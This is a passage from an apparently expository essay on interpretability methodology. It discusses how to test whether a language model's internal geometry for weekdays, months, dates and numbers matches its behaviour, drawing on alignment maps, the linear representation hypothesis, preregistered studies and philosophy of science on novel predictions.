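Most researchers who use alignment maps allow only linear ones. With this restriction, the map's score on the task with Juana and Kristi rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, instead of starting near 100 per cent. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to trust linear maps, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that the map had also learned part of the task.

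A linear map can also miss structure that is really there. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size, an arrangement that linear methods do not capture. Researchers don't even agree on which findings count as non-linear. Sutter and colleagues list the weekday circle as a non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite the same work as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. Both descriptions are defensible, because the circle lies in a flat plane although no single direction in that plane gives the order of the days. (Smooth curves fitted through the activations are another way of restricting the map.)

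Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only simple maps may miss what a network encodes, but with powerful maps they can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. No principle determines how powerful the maps should be. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, the small models they train to read information out of activations, and did not reach agreement.

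Linear maps can be too flexible even with plenty of data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this on human behaviour. They used a collection of several million judgements in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Vision networks can predict these choices from their activations. Let *x*ᵢ be a network's activation for photograph *i*, and *W* a square matrix fitted to the judgements. The similarity *S*ᵢⱼ of two photographs is the inner product of *x*ᵢ*W* and *x*ⱼ*W*, and the probability that *a* is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

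$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The constant *T* controls how random the choices are. With a full matrix *W*, several of the 20 networks came close to the highest accuracy possible given how much human answers vary, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Avitan and Golan tested whether the procedure could identify the network that had produced a set of judgements. They fitted each network to 4.5 million human judgements and set *T* so that its answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial answers. For all 20 networks, including the source, they went back to the original activations and fitted a new *W* to the artificial answers. The procedure succeeded if the source best predicted answers about photographs left out of the fitting. They ran 600 such simulations for each amount of data,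 and guessing would have succeeded in 5 per cent of them.

With a few thousand judgements, the procedure found the right network less than 20 per cent of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a smaller experiment, it succeeded in under half of the simulations, and with 4.2 million it still fell short of 80 per cent. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. When the procedure only had to tell whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer, two quite different designs, it was right about 70 per cent of the time in an enlarged set of models.

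The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was often identified as the source of data that another network had produced. Networks were harder to identify if fitting them to the human judgements had changed their geometry a lot. This makes sense because the fitted matrix can move an unsuitable representation most of the way to the required one. Good predictions are then weak evidence about the original distances. Less flexible matrices made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well.

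These percentages apply to one task and one set of networks, and they concern human judgements, whereas a test of a model's own behaviour would use its outputs. The simulations were easier in one respect than a real study of people, because the candidates always included the true source, which they never do in a real study. Accurate predictions of behaviour through a fitted linear map are therefore weak evidence for a claim about internal geometry, even on new items. Distances measured before any fitting are a better test.

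### Requiring the network to use the match

The philosopher Nicholas Shea puts the restriction on the system instead of the map. On his account, a correspondence contributes to what a system represents only if the system exploits it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this condition to language models and divides it into two requirements.

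One restriction is causal sensitivity, where later processing must respond to the internal relation. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The other is success relevance, where the system must do its task well because the correspondence holds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

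There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that certain models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular list of numbers to the activation for the country. When they added the list that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" while the model was processing other countries, it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams takes the result as a hint that processing depends on the offset between two activations. He notes that it does not show that processing depends on distances in general, so researchers have to establish sensitivity separately for each relation.

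Success relevance is harder to settle because it depends on what the task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Similarly, activations for colour words partly match the arrangement of colours in human perception, but the model may be relying on patterns in how people use those words, which happen to have a similar structure. Williams looks to training to identify the task. Training on next-word prediction rewards likely text, whereas training on feedback from human raters can also reward answers for being true.

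Requiring a system to exploit the match does exclude some of the most trivial matches. An untrained Pythia model does not succeed at the task, so its perfect alignment explains no success and fails the test of success relevance. But the exploitation condition was designed for a system that represents something outside itself, and it fits less well when the second structure is the model's own output. A model does not use its outputs to represent anything, so only causal sensitivity carries over directly. With an unrestricted map, that test is also easy to pass. The untrained models responded to interventions just as the algorithm required, because the map could write back whichever activations produced that response. Researchers who intervene still have to specify which internal relation they are changing, because the exploitation condition does not determine it.

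### Accepting the triviality

Geiger and colleagues respond by accepting the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and agree that if the class is unlimited, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They see no contradiction, because each translation correctly specifies how to control the network, though it may not give a good explanation.

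Two small circuits for the task with two pairs of items illustrate the gap. The first circuit compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the results agree. The second compares the first pair and computes the final answer directly, without storing a result for the second pair. A reversible translation of the second circuit can recover the missing result, since the final answer and the comparison of the first pair together determine it. But changing only the first comparison in the translated circuit requires replacing the rule by which the original circuit computes its answer. Many people would say that the two circuits work differently, and Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what we expect of an explanation.

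They expect an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, for example, should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. A far-fetched translation gives no reason to expect that it will predict behaviour in new cases.

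They are also somewhat reassured that the necessary maps are hard to find, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true only for the algorithm whose score stayed near 50 per cent. For the others, reversible networks learned maps with high or perfect scores, and those maps worked on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar. A requirement that maps generalise therefore needs to specify which new cases count. The map fitted to an untrained Pythia model passes on new sentences but fails on new names.

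## Fixing the expected relations before looking

Researchers have to specify in advance the layer, the relation, the distance measure and the acceptable error, as well as the new cases. The linear representation hypothesis, which many interpretability methods rely on, became popular without researchers making most of these choices.

### One feature at a time

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from two in 2022. They adopt an earlier distinction between a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak version, on which some are. The weekday circle counts against the strong version. Most researchers who invoke the hypothesis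 mean the weak version, which nothing counts against, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

The survey's remedy is to make each claim about one feature, in one model, at one location in the network, over one distribution of inputs *D*. Let *h*(*x*) be the activation for input *x* at that location and *y*(*x*) the value of the feature, such as the month that *x* refers to. The researcher also fixes a loss function ℓ, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix *W* and some list of numbers *b* satisfy

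$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell\big(W\,h(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

This condition concerns only whether the network encodes the feature. The network uses the feature if a specified intervention on the activation changes the output as a change in the feature should. Lee and colleagues separate encoding from use because a linear map can read information that the rest of the network ignores. A correlation between internal distances and output distances does not show use either, since both could follow calendar distances for separate reasons.

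Small changes to the specification can reverse the conclusion. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues tried to read the board from a network trained on Othello. Linear maps were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when they classified discs as black or white, and 99 per cent of the time when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". The choice of inputs also matters. GloVe, an older set of word representations, solved 75 per cent of the analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one.

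The definition alone is not enough to test geometry. With only twelve averaged months, as with the seven weekdays, some *W* will meet any tolerance. Testing against a null hypothesis only partly fixes this. As Lee and colleagues point out, rejecting the hypothesis that activations follow a bell-shaped distribution does not show that their structure is linear. Researchers therefore need to compare the expected structure with specific alternatives as well as with chance.

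### A specification for the months of the year

The table describes one possible test of whether a model's internal geometry for months matches its behaviour. The model and layer come from the weekday study, and the other choices are illustrative.

| What to fix | Choice for the months |
|---|---|
| Model and inputs | Llama 3.1 8B; questions such as "What month is four months after January?", for every month and every number from one to twelve |
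| Items | The twelve months, each an average over the twelve questions that have it as their answer |
| Layer and token position | Layer 28, last token of the question |
| Relation | The two nearest months to each month, which should be the month before and the month after |
| Behavioural measure | Probabilities of the twelve months and "other", averaged in the same way |
| Distances | Straight-line between activations, Hellinger between outputs |
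| Permitted alignment maps | None: each month's activation goes with the same month's output |
| Tolerance | At most one month with the wrong neighbours in the activations, and at most one in the outputs |
| Rival structures | A line from January to December; four clusters, one for each season |
| Null comparison | The same count with the names of the months shuffled, and in an untrained copy of the model |
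| When the test does not apply | The model answers fewer than half the questions correctly, or puts less than 1 per cent of its probability on wrong months |

Suppose all twelve months have the right neighbours in the outputs, but only ten do in the activations. January's nearest activations are February and March, and December's are October and November. Ten out of twelve looks like a good score, and shuffled names would get only about 0.2 months right on average. But a straight line from January to December would produce exactly this result, because the ten months in the middle have the same neighbours on a line as on a circle. Two misses exceed the tolerance, so the claim fails. A tolerance of two would have let the line pass. (Seasonal clusters would do much worse, since only the middle month of each season would have the right neighbours.)

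A correlation can also fail to distinguish a line from a circle. If the twelve months are equally spaced on a line, their 66 pairwise distances have a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the distances between months equally spaced around a circle. A researcher who required a correlation of at least 0.6 would accept either shape.

If the activations and the outputs both formed a line, they would match each other but not the calendar. Under the specification above, this is a failure. Someone who only wants to steer the model could reasonably count it as a success, as long as they decide to beforehand.

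As with the weekdays, a pass is already predictable from the calendar, so a second test could use the widths of the twelve gaps between consecutive months. The researcher would rank the gaps by width, once in the activations and once in the outputs, and require the two rankings to agree more closely than 95 per cent of random reorderings do.

Other language models provide a further baseline. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the internal geometry of eight models with their answers in two word-association tasks, using 5,000 nouns and over 17.5 million trials. Forced-choice answers matched the geometry much better than free associations did. However, similarities shared with other models explained a large part of each model's geometry. The forced-choice answers still added some information specific to the model, and this added information is the better evidence that a model's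 geometry matches its own behaviour.

Even a clear failure refutes only the claim as specified. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a preregistered test, in which the researchers recorded their prediction and analysis before running it. They trained a probe to identify, from a model's activations, the state that the model had not chosen. On 293 new pairs of cases, the probe stayed near chance, well below a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. The model had passed a competence check, so the researchers recorded the hypothesis as "not met" and ruled out using the same data to select new methods. They still could not tell whether the information was missing or the probe could not read it.

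### Where the expected relations can come from

Nobody can adjust facts about a domain, such as the order of the months, to fit the activations, but few domains have facts that definite. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model arranges 18 expressions for water, such as "sleet" and "boiling water", in the same way as numerical temperatures. They had to assign each expression a temperature, including 10 °C for fog, 12 °C for a puddle and 105 °C for steam, and other people might choose different values.

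They represented each concept by its average activation in text that expressed it, minus the average in text that did not. They then took 49 differences between pairs of water expressions, each from colder to warmer, and compared the similarities among these differences with those among the corresponding differences in degrees. The correlation was 0.62. Shuffling the labels gave an average correlation of 0.31, because two differences that share a word are similar whatever the labels, so comparing 0.62 with zero would have overstated the result.

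Cowley and colleagues also expected different professions to have matching arrangements, with doctor, patient and clinic corresponding to lawyer, client and law firm. Only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched better than they did with shuffled labels. The researchers suggested that the professions were too similar to one another for the method to work, and found that their representations were close together. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

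Statistics of the training text can explain why a network would learn a relation. The survey describes a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a single linear formula captured relations such as country and capital, whose members often occur together in the training text, but not rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives. It is not known whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear relation. Researchers also need access to the training text, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. And since the same text shapes both activations and outputs, both may follow its statistics even if the model does not use the geometry.

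Human similarity judgements are useful for things like colours or loudness, where no reference like a calendar gives the expected relations. But a network may be organised differently from a person and still have internals that match its own behaviour. Its internals may also match human judgements when its behaviour does not. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) based its prediction on the finding that people distinguish quantities by their ratio, so that 10 and 20 seem about as different as 50 and 100. In a preregistered test, two models' activations had this logarithmic spacing for all three kinds of magnitude studied, but only one model followed the human pattern in telling magnitudes apart, and only for numbers.

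An experimenter can instead build the structure into the task, for example by inventing an order for nonsense words. The experimenter then knows the correct relations exactly, and the training text is unlikely to contain them. But the model may be bad at the task, and even a clear result may not apply to anything the model ordinarily does.

The activations under test are the weakest source of expected relations. Suppose a researcher plots the activations for the months, sees a horseshoe and then tests for a horseshoe. The test will probably succeed, because the researcher chose the shape to fit these points. Holding back some of the prompts is only a partial fix, since "January" is likely to produce similar activations in the held-back prompts and the plotted ones. The horseshoe may still be a good hypothesis, but testing it requires evidence that wasn't used to choose it.

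### Scoring rival shapes

Often several shapes are plausible and there is no strong reason to prefer one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way of scoring such shapes against each other. The researcher supplies activations, a numerical label for each (such as a date expressed as a fraction of the year), and a formula for the distances that a shape implies. On a circle, two labels that differ by δ are at distance

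$$d=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

On a line the distance is simply δ. For clusters it is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the implied distance for every pair of labels.
2. Find points in three dimensions whose distances come as close as possible to the implied ones. This is ordinary multidimensional scaling, which uses the labels and ignores the activations.
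3. Fit a linear map *W* from the activations to these points, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Apply *W* to activations left out of the fitting, and measure the remaining error, called stress:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so higher scores are better.

Their prompts described three people doing something at different times, for example "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and then asked who did it first. They tested dates, durations, frequencies, times of day and events of the twentieth century. Three further tasks kept the dates or times but changed the question, for instance to who did something in spring. They tried seven shapes at every layer, including a semicircle and logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle. These are the scores of five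 shapes on four tasks in Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned model:

| Shape | Dates | Seasons | Durations | Events, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | 6.23 | **2.94** | 1.74 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 2.10 | **1.99** |
| Circle | **2.27** | 6.52 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | **6.85** | 1.16 | 0.58 |

The same shapes scored best in most of the other models. They are the shapes one would expect, though Tiblias and colleagues warn that the result for durations may be an artefact, because the durations they used were spaced logarithmically. When they shuffled the labels in a related test of durations, the line's score fell from 2.17 to 0.47, so the method does not detect a line in all data.

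Some of the margins are small. For dates, the stress was 0.10 for the circle and 0.12 for the semicircle, and the two shapes differ mainly in whether the end of December lies next to the start of January. Repeated cross-validation usually found no significant difference between the best shape and the next few. With 500 random resamples of the data, the best shape's lead was statistically significant on every task but one. But resampling the same activations adds no new evidence, and with enough resamples even a tiny difference becomes significant, so the case for a circle of dates over a semicircle is weaker than the significance test suggests.

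Some rivals also could not be tested fairly. The cluster formula requires all 365 dates to be equally far apart, which is impossible in three dimensions, so its low score is little evidence about the activations. Tiblias and colleagues found similar results with more dimensions. For seasons, almost any shape can fit, because once the activations form four separate groups, a linear map can send them to almost any four points, including four points on a line. Six of the seven shapes had a stress below 0.003. On the task that divided the dates into warm and cold months, six shapes had identical scores. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes when there are only two groups. A specification should include a check that each rival could score best if it were true and would not if it were false.

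The shape depended heavily on the token position, and also on the question. At the end of the prompt, dates formed a circle when the question was who acted first, but clusters when it was who acted in a particular season. Times of day formed a circle at the token where the time appeared, but no clear shape at the end of the prompt.

Under Lee and colleagues' distinction between encoding and use, these scores measure encoding. There is also some evidence of use, since adding noise to the three-dimensional space the method found made answers less accurate, while the same noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. But only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered better than chance, even though the shapes in the Qwen and Gemma models were just as clear. To test whether the geometry matches behaviour, researchers would also have to score the models' outputs for the same shapes.

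Tiblias and colleagues did not predict which shape would score best on which task. They tried every shape on every task and picked the best-scoring ones, so these are best treated as hypotheses for later tests.

### A preregistered test at digit boundaries

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, publicly registered predictions before collecting data. People can more easily tell two speech sounds apart when the sounds fall on opposite sides of a category boundary, such as the one between "b" and "p", than when equally different sounds fall on the same side. Cacioli expected a similar effect between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit.

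The study placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged the activations for each number in six language models. It then compared the distances between these averages with several formulas. In the continuous formula, the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. The boundary formula is

$$d_{ij}=\lvert\log x_i-\log x_j\rvert+\begin{cases}1&\text{if the pair straddles 10}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

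Cacioli fixed the added 1 in advance, so it could not be tuned to the data. Taken literally, the formula predicts that 9 and 10 are farther apart than 4 and 9. The registered criterion was much more lenient. The boundary formula only had to correlate better with the measured distances than the continuous one did, in at least half of the main layers of at least three of the five instruction-tuned models.

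| Registered prediction | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| H0: no boundary effect at 15 or 150, where the number of digits stays the same | Not falsified |
| H1: the boundary formula fits better than the continuous one | Supported at every main layer of all six models |
| H2: models discriminate better between numbers on opposite sides of the boundary | Not evaluable |
| H2b: they do so by more than their own sorting of the numbers into categories implies | Not evaluable |
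| H3: at the boundary, confidence separates right from wrong answers better than accuracy alone implies | Not evaluable |
| H4: crossing the boundary explains distances beyond the effect of magnitude | Supported; 5 to 27 per cent of the variance on average |
| H5: confidence is more informative for pairs that cross the boundary | Not evaluable |
| H6: a similar effect appears between cold and hot temperatures | Not supported |
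| H7: a base model and its instruction-tuned version have similar geometry | Supported |
| H8: some models have the geometry but cannot sort the numbers into categories | Supported |

All the predictions that could not be tested concerned behaviour. Four models picked the larger of two numbers at least 99.9 per cent of the time, which left almost no errors to analyse, and the other two were at chance. The registration had a rule for both cases. H2b could not be tested for a different reason, which was that most models had no clear boundary in how they sorted the numbers. The preregistered evidence is therefore strong for the geometry, but there is almost none for its match with behaviour. Cacioli also measured how strongly each model preferred its answer, and in five of the six models the preference was stronger for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. This result is promising, but the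 measure registered for H2 was based on accuracy.

A prediction of no effect, such as H0, needs a tolerance. At 15 the continuous formula did better, as expected. At 150 the boundary formula did slightly better in every model, by 0.012 to 0.042, which on a strict reading contradicts H0. Cacioli calls these effects negligible and suggests that they may be leakage from the much larger effect at 100. But they are not negligible compared with the effect at 10. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the boundary formula's advantage was 0.017 at 150 and 0.023 at 10.

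H6 failed because temperatures showed no effect in any model. Cacioli then concluded that the written form of numbers produces the boundary and that having learned a category is not enough. This is plausible, but it was not the registered prediction, and the boundary between "hot" and "cold" is vaguer than the one between one-digit and two-digit numbers.

H7 bears directly on whether geometry matches behaviour. The boundary formula's advantage was 0.032 in the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.023 in the instruction-tuned version. The tuned model compared numbers almost perfectly, while the base model favoured one answer position. The two versions therefore seem to have similar geometry but very different behaviour, although the base model had no chat template (the format that instruction-tuned models learn for conversations), so it may have failed at the question format rather than at comparing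 numbers. H8 has a related weakness, because a model can fail to sort numbers for reasons unrelated to categories. H8 is also hard to refute because it is a claim about "some models".

### A structure built by the experimenter

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, built three domains with the same structure, so there was no need to find a natural one. Each has 16 states in a loop, written as the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, or four-digit binary strings. A model can perform three operations: move to the next state, move to the previous one, or reflect the state so that the first becomes the last. Shan asked whether the internal difference between two operations in one domain would have the same effect in another.

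For example, Shan recorded Qwen2.5 7B's activation when it had to give the number before 3, and subtracted its activation when it had to give the number after 3. A rule fixed in advance paired 3 with the letter i. Without fitting an alignment map, Shan then added the difference to the model's activation while it was working out the letter after i. If the operation transfers, the model's preference should move from j towards h.

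The study had 36 candidates, one for each combination of two task wordings, three pairs of domains and six changes of operation. A candidate was eligible only if the model answered nearly all the ordinary questions correctly. The candidate then had to work in both directions between the domains, and to beat both random changes of the same size and a difference taken from the wrong operations. Shan chose the layers using one set of data and confirmed the results on another, which was inaccessible until that choice was final. The plans are better described as "pre-specified" than "preregistered", because they went into a private record rather than a public registry and outsiders have to trust its dates.

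In the first set, 5 of the 12 eligible candidates passed, and in the second, 3 of 6 did. The only candidate to pass in both was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with one of the two wordings. Of the other four that passed in the first set, two were ineligible in the second and two failed. The other two that passed in the second set had not passed in the first, and Shan did not count them. An earlier stage of the project had stopped before any interventions because the model gave the exact answer only 61 per cent of the time.

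Most of the 36 candidates were never properly tested because the model could not do the underlying tasks reliably enough. The results are therefore weak evidence against a shared structure, and they support transfer in only one narrow case. Even in that case, the intervention moved the model's preference 55 per cent of the way to the new answer, while a difference taken from the wrong operations moved it 29 per cent, so about half of the effect was not specific to the operation. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same numbers, but used the same model and inputs.

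## The requirement of novel predictions

Shan uses a second set of data because a claimed match between geometry and behaviour gains support when it correctly predicts something that nobody used to find it. Reproducing the data used to find the match is weak evidence for it, because the researchers might have adjusted the analysis until it fitted.

### New facts and unused facts

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a prediction novel. In 1970 Imre Lakatos argued that a good theory should predict facts that nobody yet knew, or that existing knowledge made unlikely. Requiring the fact to be discovered after the theory is too strict, because a fact that is already known can also strongly support a theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the size of the difference,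 about 43 arcseconds a century, without any constant he could have adjusted to fit it. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory was designed to solve. John Worrall proposed a simpler test, under which a fact is novel if researchers did not use it to build the theory. Philosophers call this use-novelty. For example, if researchers use the result of one experiment to set a free constant in a theory, that result gives the theory little support. The theory may then predict the results of other experiments, and those results can support it.

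If a researcher picks layer 28 because the weekday loop looks clearest there, the loop at that layer is not novel. The probabilities the model assigns to wrong days are novel, even if another team published them years ago, as long as they didn't influence the choice of layer.

In 2003, Roger White described the contrast as one between prediction and accommodation, which means building a theory to fit the data. A successful prediction is evidence that the theorist has a reliable way of finding true theories, so it gives some extra reason to believe the theory. Accommodation provides no such evidence, because a theory built to fit the data will fit them whether or not the theorist's method is reliable.

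### Does novelty matter in itself?

John Maynard Keynes thought in 1921 that prediction had no special value, because how well evidence supports a hypothesis doesn't depend on which came first. Two laboratories might have the same activations, the same outputs and the same hypothesis about a circle, but one wrote the hypothesis down before seeing the data and the other afterwards. It would be odd if the data supported the hypothesis better in one laboratory than in the other.

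Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober largely accepted this in 2004, but argued that novelty still matters as a sign that a hypothesis is not overfitted. A hypothesis is overfitted if it follows accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. A researcher who fitted a hypothesis to all the data may have overfitted it, while one who correctly predicted unseen data cannot have fitted the accidents in those data. Novelty adds nothing if we know exactly how a researcher chose the hypothesis and the method properly penalised complexity. The researcher who used all the data may then have the better hypothesis, because it is based on more data.

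This account seems right for interpretability, where an extra analysis takes little effort and readers rarely know how many the researchers tried. Seven days have 5,040 orderings, but these form only 360 different loops, because a loop can start at any day and run in either direction. Activations arranged around a loop at random would therefore be in calendar order one time in 360. A researcher who tries the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with two distance measures and three token positions runs 192 analyses. If these were independent, at least one would show calendar order 41 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it could still be far above one in 360. If the researcher reports all 192 analyses, readers can correct for the search without new data. If the researcher reports only the best one, readers need a successful prediction on new data.

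### Grades of novelty for geometry and behaviour

"Fresh material" can mean several things, and each excludes a different explanation of a match.

| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Find the weekday loop with one set of questions, then test it with other wordings | The match depends on accidents of wording | The arrangement is a coincidence that recurs in every prompt |
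| Items | Fit an alignment map on eleven months, then predict the position of the twelfth | The map has only memorised the items | Geometry and behaviour both follow the calendar, but separately |
| Relation | Find the match from the order of the days, then predict which gap between neighbours is widest | The match goes no further than order | Both sides inherit their spacing from the training text |
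| Context | Redefine the order of the days in the prompt, then predict the new geometry and the new answers | The geometry is a fixed product of training | The new geometry forms, but the model does not use it |
| Intervention | Change an activation, then predict the change in the output | Later processing ignores the activation | The intervention also changed something else, which caused the effect |

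A linear map can fit almost any seven items, whether or not it has found real structure. Holding out whole items addresses this problem, while holding out prompts does not, because the map cannot be adjusted to fit an item it has not seen. Suppose a researcher assigns the twelve months to evenly spaced points on a circle and fits a map from the activations to those points, leaving out March. The gap between February and April is 60 degrees, so a map that had found no real structure would put March there about one time in six. The researcher can repeat the test with each month left out in turn, although the twelve trials are not independent because they share most of their data.

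A relation is new only if it does not follow from the relation used in the fitting. For example, the seven gaps between neighbouring days on a weekday loop determine all 21 distances between days along the loop, so those distances are not new once the gaps have been fitted.

Meeting one grade does not imply meeting the grades above it in the table. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, for example, predicted the effects of interventions but failed on new names.

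### What a successful prediction establishes

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the search for falsifiable explanations of neural networks. The explanations must also concern the network itself rather than the software around it, name real entities, and trace causes step by step. The paper discusses each of these three conditions at some length when it defines the field, but does not say there what being falsifiable requires.

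Their account of explanation fills part of the gap by linking understanding to compression. We understand some observations when we have a shorter description from which we could reproduce them or predict further ones. A table that lists each day's activation beside its output is no shorter than the data and predicts nothing about a new item. The claim that the days are evenly spaced on a circle replaces the 21 distances between pairs of days with a single number, the radius, and could easily be wrong. They also think the thing to explain about a network is how it generalises to unseen data, which an explanation of only the observed cases leaves out.

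They call an explanation faithful to the extent that it gives both the correct outputs and intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at every layer. They say that how close the match must be depends on the purpose, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than rough steering does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the claim that such explanations name real things with Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument, which holds that the novel successes of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin made a point in 2023 that weighs against this kind of reasoning. They observed that researchers who compare artificial networks with brains often argue that if a network works as the brain does, its activations will predict brain activity, and then conclude from successful predictions that the network does work as the brain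 does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because different mechanisms can give the same measurements, as a sundial and a quartz watch do on a sunny afternoon.

The same fallacy is easy to commit when studying a single model. If the model's internal distances match its output distances, a researcher may infer from the match alone that the model uses its weekday loop to produce its answers.

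A novel prediction does not repair the logic, because its success is one more consequence of the hypothesis. What it can change is the probability that the result would have occurred anyway. For a hypothesis *H* and a result *E*,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

If the researchers would have found a match in any network, a match is about equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so finding one should not change our minds. If the prediction was certain to succeed under the hypothesis and had a 5 per cent chance otherwise, its success multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 20. The resulting probability also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with, as Colin Howson argued in his objection to the no-miracles argument. If one in a hundred hypotheses of this kind is true, multiplying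 the odds by 20 raises the probability to only about 17 per cent.

A failed prediction does not have this weakness, since it refutes the hypothesis if the measurement and the other assumptions were sound.

### A scrambled week

Ordinary weekday questions can't show whether a model's geometry follows the calendar because of its training or because of what it is doing at the moment, since both give the same order. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) separated the two explanations by redefining the calendar in their prompts, so that Monday might follow Wednesday. They told the model that the normal order did not apply, then asked which day came a given number of steps after another.

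A model's activations should stay in calendar order if it retrieves a stored weekday loop, and should take the declared order if the prompt determines the relations. The result was uncertain beforehand because Park and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the calendar order largely remained when they taught a model a new arrangement through examples instead of a rule.

David and Fomin tested eight models with ten scrambled orders. For each day, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over 36 questions, at a layer three quarters of the way through the network. They used this depth for every model without tuning it. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the dissimilarity of the activations for each pair of days and the number of steps separating those days, once with steps counted around the declared loop and once around the calendar. They did the same for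 months.

| Model | Days, declared order | Months, declared order | Days, calendar | Months, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

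The eighth model was Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in the weekday study. It scored only 0.08 for the declared order, so the effect does not appear in every model that has a weekday loop.

In Gemma-31B, the correlations reversed when the prompt gave the ordinary calendar instead of the scrambled order, at −0.10 for the scrambled order and 0.87 for the calendar. With the scrambled prompt, none of the 5,040 possible orderings fitted the activations better than the declared one. The paper reports 15 orderings tied for first place, which is puzzling because each loop corresponds to exactly 14 orderings. The declared order also came out ahead when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, though by about half as much.

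To test whether the activations merely reflect which names are next to each other in the prompt, the researchers compared the distance between the first and last items in the list with the distance between typical neighbours. In Gemma-31B the ratio was 2.09 for a plain list and 2.19 when the prompt named the two end items together without relating them. It fell to 1.09, almost a closed loop, when the prompt stated that the last item was followed by the first. In Qwen-27B the same statement reduced the ratio only from 1.96 to 1.36.

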